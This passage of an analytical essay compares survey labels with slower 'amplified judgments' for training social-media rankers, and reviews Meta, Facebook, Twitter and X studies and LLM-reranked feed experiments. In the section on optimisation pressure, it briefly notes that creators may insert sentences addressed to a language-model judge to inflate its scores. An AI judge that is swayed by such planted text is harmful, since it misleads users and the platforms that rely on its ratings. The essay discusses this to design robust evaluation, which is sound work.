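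Meta compared its survey model for Reels with the rule of thumb it had used before to guess people's interests. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. The share of predicted matches that were real rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, and the share of real matches that the system found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. These figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched the user's interests, so a model that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time. That is slightly better than the old rule and about ten points worse than the new model.

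### Who answers

Survey answers are scarcer than clicks and likes, though Li and colleagues consider them a more direct sign of satisfaction. Random sampling partly makes up for the scarcity. A small group of users often accounts for most likes and comments, so engagement data overrepresent their tastes, and people can manipulate the data by liking or reporting things strategically. A random survey also reaches people who never like, comment or report. In the study by Bakhshi and colleagues, the survey could appear after any video, including one the user had skipped.

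People can still dismiss the survey, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose an app surveys 1,000 frequent users, of whom 80% like what they see, and 1,000 occasional users, of whom 40% do. The true average is 60%. If 4% of the frequent users and 1% of the occasional ones answer, the app gets 40 replies from the first group, 32 of them favourable, and 10 from the second, four of them favourable. The raw average is 72%. The usual remedy is to weight each reply:

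weight = 1/probability that such a user answers

Each frequent user's reply then counts 25 times and each occasional user's 100 times, which brings the average back to 60%.

Bakhshi and colleagues estimated how likely people were to answer the survey from their age, region, activity and time on the platform. After weighting, the people who answered closely resembled the whole group on all of these. But weighting can't correct for differences the platform doesn't record. If occasional users answer mostly when a video has pleased them, the platform will overestimate how happy they are, however it weights their replies.

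Buttons such as "see less like this" are always available, but few people press them. Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users use their ranking controls, apart from following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by using techniques such as prompts and more visible controls. Facebook posts received about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, but negative feedback was still useful for ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2022 of a model that predicts dislikes from signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Using the model in ranking raised people's survey ratings of whether posts were worth their time by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. A platform can therefore improve survey answers to some extent without training on surveys.

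### What the question measures

Small changes in wording can change the answers. Several people at the workshop had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry, and between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" People also rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking whether a post is worth somebody's time doesn't separate the good from the very good, because most posts are. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding".

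Bakhshi and colleagues asked three groups of users different questions about videos. The first group said how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", which the researchers call Retentive Relevance. The second said how well the video matched their interests, and the third said whether it was worth their time. Average answers about returning correlated at 0.58 with those about interests and 0.63 with those about time. For lessons, motivational videos and do-it-yourself content, intention to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with time (0.51). A platform that asks only one of these questions will therefore favour somewhat different content from one that asks another.

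All three would miss part of what matters to Leila. At five past midnight she could truthfully say that the statistics video matched her interests, was worth her time and made her likely to return, and the platform still wouldn't know that she had wanted to be asleep.

Choosing the question also gives the company power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. The choice may have had good effects, but if the claim is true, users' answers were not an independent reason for demoting posts.

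### Measured effects on feeds

Companies want to know whether survey-based ranking affects retention (whether people keep using the platform). Several platforms told the 2024 workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. The result depended on the survey's wording and on whether they counted visits or views. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about retention, but they did have evidence that survey-based ranking affects content. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

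*Retentive Relevance* was an attempt to find a question that does predict retention. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers to their question across 18 countries, along with 58,872 answers about interests and 76,263 about time. They trained models to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model used the person's past activity, their activity that day, their reactions to the video, and basic facts about the person and the video. Each of the other models also used one survey answer.

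| Information given to the model | All users: accuracy | All users: AUC | Users with little history: accuracy | Users with little history: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

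Only the question about returning made a significant difference. This is useful to a company, especially for new users, but it is not surprising that people's plans to return predict whether they do. It also doesn't show that returning is good for them. The man who watches celebrity trials at one in the morning might correctly say that he is very likely to be back tomorrow, and wish that he weren't. The result is mixed for a platform that aims to find content people value, because "worth your time", the question closest to that aim, made no significant difference.

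Also, the table is based on people's real answers, but a ranker has only predicted ones. Bakhshi and colleagues predict the answers with logistic regression, using information the platform already has about the user and the video. Predicting the answers could lose much of what made the real ones informative.

The researchers tested the predictions in a 14-day experiment, using the boosts and penalties described above. Visits per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. At that rate, somebody who opens the app ten times a day would open it about once more in a year. The effects on unwanted content were larger, with reported content falling by 1.36%, negative feedback by about 1.5% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. People also liked slightly more videos and skipped slightly fewer. The researchers list only the statistically significant changes. They acknowledge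 that two weeks is too short to establish effects on long-term value to users, and that the question concerns one video at a time, so it misses the effects of a whole session.

Meta reports much larger changes from the survey on Reels. In experiments with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. The feed showed more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular. Meta says retention improved as well, but gives no figure. The survey results show that a platform can raise its ratings by ranking for them, which is unsurprising because the model was trained to predict answers to the same question. The experiment didn't test whether users would still rate those videos highly the next day.

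Ranking changes usually have little effect on broader attitudes such as satisfaction and wellbeing. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and compared users with a group who kept the old feed. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing after six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01.

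These null results don't prove that feeds have no effect on people's lives. For example, an experiment that changes some users' feeds leaves creators' incentives mostly as they were, so it can't show what would happen if creators made different videos. One platform suggested asking about a whole session, as a compromise between surveys about one item and surveys about life in general. Some platforms already do this at the start of the next visit, when the user has had time away from the app. Of these surveys, this kind comes closest to Leila's next-morning verdict, but it covers the whole evening and can't identify which video kept her up.

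### Where answers and behaviour disagree

The clearest public comparison of survey answers and engagement comes from outside the companies. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

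As on other platforms, people spend more time on Twitter with the engagement-based ranking, but Milli's participants preferred its tweets to the chronological ones by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement-based ranking also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24), and participants felt worse about that side after reading them. Comparing the two feeds controls for whom people follow, so users' choice to follow angry accounts doesn't fully explain the difference.

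Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, out of the roughly 20 collected. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

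The drawback may depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference rather than an automatic bias. If so, giving people time to reflect might not make their judgments less partisan, though those judgments could be better argued.

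Milli's feed also drew on a small pool of tweets, half of which had been picked for engagement, whereas a platform could choose from thousands, including civil ones from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side. Their feed had an advantage over any real one because it used each person's actual answers. A platform that had to predict those answers would get less of both the benefit and the drawback. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they gave their answers in a single sitting.

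Facebook found a similar conflict in its own data. In 2020 it asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, to build models that would demote posts that gave people bad experiences. In an internal analysis, posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world" and less likely to be rated "good for the world". Mark Zuckerberg had described the same pattern two years earlier, when he wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even if they say afterwards that they don't like it.

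Data like these can mislead because a platform has answers only about posts it has shown. Suppose a feed shows a post if it is either very engaging or very good. The dull posts it shows will then all be good, and many of the engaging ones won't be, so the two qualities will seem to conflict even if they are unrelated among posts in general. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the specialists at their workshop felt there was often enough evidence to infer a real conflict, particularly for content about politics and health.

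Whether a post is "good for the world" is also a different question from whether it is good for the user. An accurate report on a famine might be both, while a joke at a politician's expense might be good for Leila's mood but bad for public debate. To serve users and protect other people, a platform would need to answer both questions and decide how much each answer should count.

### Paid panels

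Facebook also paid people to examine their feeds at length. Around 2011 it had replaced a fairly simple ranking formula with a machine-learning system that adapted to each user's behaviour, according to Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products*. Its engineers then looked for subtler evidence in that behaviour and learned, for example, that liking a story before reading it is much weaker evidence of a person's opinion than liking it afterwards.

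In summer 2014 Facebook set up a panel it called its feed quality panel. A press report quoted in Carrigan's *The Rise of Human Centred Data Science at Facebook* (2016) describes several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, who came to an office every day to give detailed feedback on their own feeds. We Need More Science's *Facebook Is Making News Feed Better By Asking Real People Direct Questions* (2015), a blog post based on reporting by Steven Levy, reports that the panel started smaller, with 30 people in Knoxville. By January 2015 it had 600 people around the country, working four hours a day from home. Each saw 30 top stories in random order and answered questions about them.

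If 30 stories filled a four-hour shift, each story took about eight minutes. At $20 an hour, the wage assumed in the earlier estimates, the panel would have produced 18,000 judgments a day for $48,000, or $2.67 each. Answering six subquestions at two minutes each would take 12 minutes, so the panel is the nearest precedent for slow judgment on a large scale. Panelists also judged stories from their own feeds, so strangers didn't have to guess what was good for them.

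The panel helped explain what people's clicks meant. The Next Web (2015) reported that people often like a friend's post to show their connection with the friend rather than because the story interests them, and that this is less true of ordinary news stories. Commercial posts still matched people's interests less well than Facebook wanted. A one-question survey could have revealed that likes and interest differ, but learning why would have required people to explain themselves.

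Panel members were paid to go through every story in their feeds, so they had little chance to show which ones would have kept them scrolling past midnight. Rating stories one at a time also hides the effect of the mix. Someone might give top marks to a friend's news of a death in the family and to another friend's wedding photos without wanting a feed of 30 such posts. Facebook hoped to eventually question all its users. Its Reels survey now asks a random sample of them one question instead of interviewing them in detail.

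Other companies pay people to judge items on behalf of viewers in general. YouTube's evaluators follow written guidelines, much as Google's search raters do, and the company predicts which videos are authoritative and which are sensational. Pinterest combines in-app surveys with manual labels of content quality, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, and has published a guide to encourage other companies to do the same. Such labels can't capture what is good for a particular person, but there is better evidence of their long-term effects than of those of surveys.

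When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality scores, including the one for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Both companies would have drawn the wrong conclusion about retention if they had stopped after a few weeks, and the public experiment on *Retentive Relevance* lasted only two weeks.

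## Would amplified judgments beat survey labels once a ranker is trained on them?

Platforms already use survey answers to rank content, with small but measurable benefits. Amplified judgments made by people cost far more per label than survey answers, so they are worth buying only if they produce a better feed for the same money.

### The same money spent on either signal

A label can be wrong in two ways. Its bias is the error that remains however many labels a platform averages, such as people's tendency to rate sensational videos too generously at first. Its variance measures random scatter, which averages out as labels accumulate. If a platform estimates one quantity from n independent labels, then:

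expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

The quantity might be how glad viewers are, on average, to have seen sensational health videos. Suppose a survey label costs $0.05 and has a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 1, while an amplified judgment costs $5 and has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.5. All of these figures are invented. With a budget of B dollars:

error with surveys = 0.09 + 0.05/B

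error with amplified judgments = 0.01 + 2.5/B

| Budget for one quantity | Survey labels | Squared error | Amplified judgments | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 200 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.260 |
| $30 | 600 | 0.092 | 6 | 0.093 |
| $100 | 2,000 | 0.091 | 20 | 0.035 |
| $1,000 | 20,000 | 0.090 | 200 | 0.013 |

Surveys and amplified judgments are equally accurate at a budget of about $31. Surveys are more accurate below that budget and amplified judgments above it. Spending more on surveys hardly helps, because nearly all of their error is bias.

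The total cost depends on how many quantities the platform has to estimate. At $31 per quantity, estimating one for each of 50 kinds of content would cost $1,550, but estimating one for each of 10 million users would cost over $300 million. Amplified judgments are therefore better suited to learning general lessons, such as how far to discount a sensational title, than to learning each person's tastes.

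The $31 is sensitive to the assumptions. If the surveys' bias were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the errors would be equal at $196. If amplified judgments were as biased as surveys, they would never be worth the extra money. But a cheap language model could answer the subquestions for about a tenth of a cent per pair, well below the assumed price of a survey label. If its judgments kept the same bias and variance, they would be more accurate at any budget. Nobody has measured the bias or the variance, and the bias matters more.

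A platform would need to replace the invented figures with its own measurements. It could estimate variance by repeating the whole procedure on the same user-video pairs with different raters or fresh model calls. The main burden of collecting survey labels is users' annoyance, which the platform could measure by surveying some people more often and seeing whether they use the app less. It would estimate bias by comparing both kinds of label with the same users' considered verdicts a day and a month later. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, measuring an average difference to within 0.1 takes about 384 verdicts. At five minutes each and $20 an hour, that costs about $640 for each kind of content. The platform should measure each kind separately, because a bias that is the same for all content doesn't change the order of a feed.

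### Correcting many cheap labels with a few costly ones

A platform can also buy both kinds of label. It collects survey answers from many viewers and amplified judgments for a random few of them, then uses the overlap to correct the rest:

estimate = average amplified judgment + λ × (average survey answer from the other viewers − average survey answer from the viewers with both labels)

Suppose 200 people rate a video from 1 to 5, and the platform also obtains amplified judgments for 18 of them. Those 18 gave the video an average of 4.2 in the survey, and the other 182 gave it 3.9. The amplified judgments average 3.5. Since the 18 liked the video more than the others did, their amplified judgments are probably a little high too. With λ at 0.57, the estimate falls to 3.5 + 0.57 × (3.9 − 4.2), or about 3.33.

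Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, because the cheap labels are usually a model's predictions. The best λ depends on how strongly the two labels correlate across viewers. At the prices above, 200 survey answers and 18 amplified judgments cost $100. The expected squared error of this mix is about 0.022 if the correlation is 0.8, 0.031 if it is 0.5, and 0.037 if it is 0.2. Spending the full $100 on amplified judgments gives an error of 0.035, so the surveys aren't worth their cost at a correlation of 0.2.

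The costly labels have to come from a random sample, not just from cases where the judge is uncertain. The method removes the surveys' bias but not the bias of the amplified judgments, which here adds 0.01 to the squared error however much the platform spends. To remove that too, the platform could correct the amplified judgments in the same way, using a smaller number of users' own later verdicts.

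The formula corrects an average. To correct the score for a particular video and user, a platform could train a model to predict the difference between the two labels. The 2018 study of slow judgments couldn't properly test this approach.

### When the ranker selects for high scores

So far the labels have only had to be accurate on average. But a ranker trained on them favours items that the judge overrates, and how much harm this does depends on the kind of error.

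Suppose the true values of 1,000 candidate videos follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the judge's errors have a variance of 0.5, the top-scoring video has an average score of about 4.0 but a true value of about 2.6. With an error variance of 1, its score is about 4.6 and its true value about 2.3. Errors of this kind make the feed worse than its scores suggest, but the top-scoring video is still much better than a random one.

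Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one video in 1,000 contains something that makes the judge score it about 6 when its true value is −2. About 63% of shortlists of 1,000 will contain at least one such video, and one will nearly always rank first. A random test of 500 videos would have a 61% chance of containing none, so the judge could pass the test and still put a harmful video at the top of most feeds.

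The sheer number of survey labels gives them some protection against this. If a new kind of video reaches a million people, thousands may answer a survey about it, and the platform can correct its predictions within days. But if the video makes a good first impression on everybody, more surveys won't reveal the problem. Amplified judgments could, because somebody checks the video's claims. However, a platform that buys only a few thousand judgments may not have any for that kind of video. A language model can check every video, but all its copies will make the same mistakes.

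Creators then adapt to whatever the ranker rewards. Vendrov and Nixon note that intelligence agencies and search-optimization companies already attack large recommenders constantly. A commenter on their essay added that creators respond even to small changes in ranking and concluded that recommenders might be harder to align than far more advanced AI.

In Leila's statistics video, 11 of the 12 main claims (92%) are correct. If the presenter added 40 trivial true claims, the share would rise to 98% without improving the lesson. A presenter could also add exercises that nobody needs, or speak calmly for the first few minutes and save the accusations for later. If a language model reads the transcript, some creators will try adding sentences addressed to the model. Creators can influence surveys with simpler tricks, such as flattering viewers or asking them to give top marks if a survey appears.

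Creators who adapt to the ranker can also improve their content. If accuracy raises a video's rank and the judge checks accuracy properly, the easiest way to get a high score may be to stop making false claims. A platform should therefore give the most weight to subquestions that are easier to satisfy honestly than to fake. It should also keep some later verdicts out of training. If the judge's scores keep rising but those verdicts don't improve, the ranker or the creators are exploiting a weakness in the judge.

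### Shah's objections and Vendrov's case

In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, Rohin Shah objected to training on considered judgments. His exchange with Vendrov probably took place in 2021, since a note in the essay dated 18 October 2021 credits one of his comments. In that note, Vendrov and Nixon concede that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders is weak and speculative.

Vendrov expected optimizing for considered judgments to be "hugely positive across most worlds", even those where recommenders cause no particular problem. His reasons were much the same as for trying amplification. It would benefit users directly and provide lessons for AI research. Vendrov and Nixon had estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on the largest platforms, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be equivalent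 to a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything.

Shah replied that a large scale also makes mistakes larger. He argued that it is hard to tell whether a change will do good or harm unless it addresses a known problem. He gave several hypothetical examples of how considered judgments could go wrong.

In the first case, a company collects as many considered judgments as it can afford, which is only a few thousand, and trains a model on them. The model then gives high scores to terrible content that was missing from its training data. For example, it might recommend posts that encourage suicidal people to kill themselves, because it has learned that encouraging people to do what they want is good.

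This objection applies less to surveys, which supply far more labels, though they too are sparse for rare content. The objection has also weakened since 2021, because a current language model can recognize a post that encourages suicide without any examples from the platform, and a firm rule against such posts would override whatever the judge had learned about people's wishes. But a rule covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. The broader worry is unforeseen dangers, and a large number of surveys and complaints may guard against those better than a small number of careful judgments.

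In Shah's second example, the people who supply the judgments differ from other users, so the recommender learns to avoid "mindless fun" and becomes nearly unusable for those who wanted it. Surveys have the same problem, since most people ignore them. But volunteers who spend five minutes on each judgment are likely to be even less typical than people who tap a star rating. Weighting can't correct for a dislike of mindless fun unless the platform has measured it, perhaps by asking a random sample of users and paying them enough that most agree to answer.

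The third example is a problem even with perfect sampling. People might be bad at considered judgments and remove all the "unvirtuous fun" from their feeds, then find the result dull and stop using the app. Shah thought this would probably be bad, since most people he knew who weren't focused on productivity either liked these products or felt neutral about them.

This objection hardly applies to ordinary surveys, because people answer them while they are still enjoying the video. It is the most serious of the three for amplified judgments, whose supposed advantage is their slowness. A considered judgment needn't be stern, and the man who watched the celebrity trial might still say that he needed the distraction. But the wording of the subquestions could push him towards a stern answer. "Does it serve a goal you hold?" sounds like a question about self-improvement, and somebody who watches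 comedy to relax may not think of relaxing as a goal. A platform could check for this by asking people about the same comedy clips in several ways and seeing whether those who reject the clips on reflection miss them when they are no longer shown.

Another commenter suggested that panels of ordinary citizens could deliberate about what recommenders should do. Shah agreed that this could help but had no strong reason to expect it to. He also doubted one of the commenter's goals, bridging divides between groups, because news and politics nearly always divide people. A ranker pursuing it might stop showing them and leave the public ignorant. Researchers have since tested feeds designed to bridge divides on thousands of people.

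### Feeds reordered by language models

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile political posts make Americans colder towards the other party. They reported the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed on X, and a language model checked every political post for eight things, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The judge was therefore a checklist with a fixed rule for combining the answers, under which a post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

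The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one part, with 727 participants, it then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The researchers compared each group with people whose feeds kept their usual order.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while using the feed, though these differences disappeared by the final survey. The preprint reports no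 significant change in visits, time spent, reposts or likes. In the first part, the extension only moved posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they avoided removing any because of concerns about censorship.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run from September 2024 to February 2025, that again used a browser extension to change people's feeds, on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

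| Feed | What changed | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning moved up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Same, and insults, outrage and attacks on groups moved down | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans replaced political posts | Not significant |
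| Diverse Approval | Posts that a language model expected average Republicans and Democrats both to value replaced other political and social posts | Not significant |
| Add News | News from 95 credible sources made up as much as 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five feeds, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The study had ten main outcomes, so even if none of the changes had any effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests were independent. However, the estimates for all five feeds were in the same direction, and the overall result is similar to that of Piccardi and colleagues.

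The effects on time spent varied by platform. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, which adds up to about two hours a year. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current feed isn't necessarily the best one, even for its own business.

However, users were slightly less happy with their experience. On an index of four questions about the previous two weeks, people with the new feeds scored 0.038 standard deviations lower than the control group. The decline came mainly from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The researchers suggest that bad news upsets people, that posts contradicting their beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. Add News had the lowest score on this index even though it did best on the outcome that interested the researchers. A platform that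 judged posts only by their effect on hostility would have missed the decline in users' experience.

People's knowledge of the news didn't change significantly in the study, which is some reassurance about Shah's fear of an ignorant public. But Add News was meant to improve that knowledge and didn't, which supports his view that the effects of changing a feed are hard to predict.

Neither experiment tested considered judgments or asked participants a day later whether they were glad to have seen particular posts. Researchers chose the criteria, and the main results concern attitudes to political parties. Diverse Approval came closest to predicting what people would value, but it used a language model's estimates for the average Republican and the average Democrat, and participants given it spent significantly less time on X.

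Two other studies started from what users want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labelled the values that posts express, and a program reordered people's feeds according to the values that mattered to them. Participants could tell the new feeds from their usual ones more often than chance. This shows that the labels made a visible difference, but not that the feeds were better.

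*Social Media Feed Elicitation* asked for that verdict. Its interviewer, a language model, raised refinements and borderline cases that people hadn't considered, so they had to think before answering. Afterwards 48% preferred the feed built from their interview, 29% preferred the alternative and 23% were neutral. People also wanted more of the individual posts and rejected fewer. A stripped-down version of the system brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the additional questions were useful. People whose first descriptions had left out something specific to them benefited most, and participants didn't find the interview a significant burden. But some may have preferred the feed because they had just helped to design it.

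These experiments show that language models can judge whole feeds as people use them. In Piccardi's study, the judging added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed, which is acceptable in an experiment but too slow for a product. A distilled judge would remove most of that delay. The experiments changed feeds for only a small number of desktop users, so creators had no reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to grow if a whole platform adopts this kind of ranking, because journalists, politicians and other creators would have a reason to be more constructive. Creators might also learn to write posts that the classifier rates as constructive but that aren't.

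### Commercial incentives

Shah also asked why outsiders should expect to improve on the companies' own work, unless the companies' interests conflict with those of their users. Advertising creates one such conflict, because companies earn more from it when people stay longer. A feed that let Leila go to bed on time would show her fewer advertisements that evening. Employees may also have little reason to work on features that don't affect the metrics they are judged by. Vendrov thought this was why Facebook had no switch for inflammatory political news. He guessed that 99% of users would never touch one, so adding it wouldn't change any metric the company tracked.

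Competition may make this worse. Vendrov described the large platforms as competing for people's time, and suggested that a monopoly might treat users better because it could tolerate losing some of that time. Another participant thought the opposite could be true, since people who can't find their favourite content elsewhere have to accept whatever feed they get.

Companies also have reasons to want satisfied users. The Netflix engineer in the discussion pointed out that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, so viewing time is valuable only if it keeps people subscribed. One commenter argued that focusing too much on time spent damages a company's brand, invites regulation and eventually drives users away. Vendrov and Nixon expected companies to invest heavily once someone had shown that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. They thought the main obstacle was that the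 research was too risky for any one company to pay for.

Whether the long-term gain outweighs the short-term loss depends on how many people stay. Suppose a new ranking reduces the time people spend by 1% but also lowers the share who leave each month from 2% to 1.9%. The average user then stays for 52.6 months instead of 50 and spends about 4% more time on the platform in total. A two-week experiment would easily detect the 1% loss but probably miss the change in departures. The company might therefore reject a ranking that would have made it more money.

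A company could also use better knowledge of what people want on reflection for other purposes. Vendrov and Nixon warn that a company able to support people's long-term goals could also become deeply embedded in their lives. If the app knows that Leila wants to learn statistics, it can use that to bring her back every night. Surveys carry less of this risk because they reveal less about her.

### An experiment that could decide the question

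A platform could settle much of this by randomly dividing users into three groups. The first would get a feed ranked by engagement alone, the second a feed ranked by engagement and predicted survey answers, and the third a feed ranked by engagement and predicted amplified judgments. The second and third feeds would have the same labelling budget. At the invented prices, $500,000 would buy 10 million survey answers or 100,000 amplified judgments. The budget should include users' time and the cost of any verdicts the platform uses for training.

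The engineers would use the same kind of model to predict both kinds of label, but they would also have to decide how much weight each prediction gets in the ranking. If amplified judgments had twice the influence of surveys, a difference between the feeds might come from the weights rather than the labels. The engineers could first test several weights on other users, then give each signal the weight that cuts time spent by a fixed amount, such as 1%.

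The main outcome would be users' later verdicts. The platform would pick random items from each person's feed, remind the person of them the next day and a month later, and ask whether the person was glad to have seen each one. This question should differ from the survey question and the subquestions. Otherwise, a feed could do well just because its model had learned to predict answers to that wording. The sample should include comedy and other light entertainment, to show whether harmless fun is rated poorly on reflection.

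With one verdict per person, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. At the earlier rate of $1.67 per verdict, verdicts for three groups would cost about $196,000. Detecting a fall in monthly departures from 2% to 1.9% would take about 300,000 people per group over one month, or about 53,000 over six months. Six months also gives most people time to get used to a new feed, which Stray and colleagues report usually takes about three months.

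A fourth group would make the results easier to interpret. Its feed would use careful overall ratings from people who had as much time as the third group's raters but no subquestions. If the third and fourth groups were equally glad of what they saw, the benefit would come from taking more time to think, and the platform could stop splitting the question into subquestions.

If people in the third group gave the best verdicts and stayed at least as long as the others, the platform would have good reason to use amplified judgments. If the second group did as well as the third, surveys would be enough. The choice would be harder if the third group gave better verdicts but more of its members left. The platform could then ask a random sample of those who left whether they were glad to be spending their time elsewhere. If they said the feed had become dull, Shah's third objection would be right.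 If they said they had been trying to quit for years, the feed would have served them well, and the company would have to decide whether it could afford to lose them.

Outside researchers could run a smaller version without a platform's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide by Piccardi's team, explains how to reorder posts in real time with a browser extension. With as many participants as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, split into three equal groups, researchers could detect a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations from one verdict per person, and smaller differences from several. They couldn't change feeds in phone apps this way, and if they only reordered posts, they would be limited to those the platform had already selected. They also couldn't see how creators respond. To test that, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country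 or language, so that local creators got most of their audience from the new feed.
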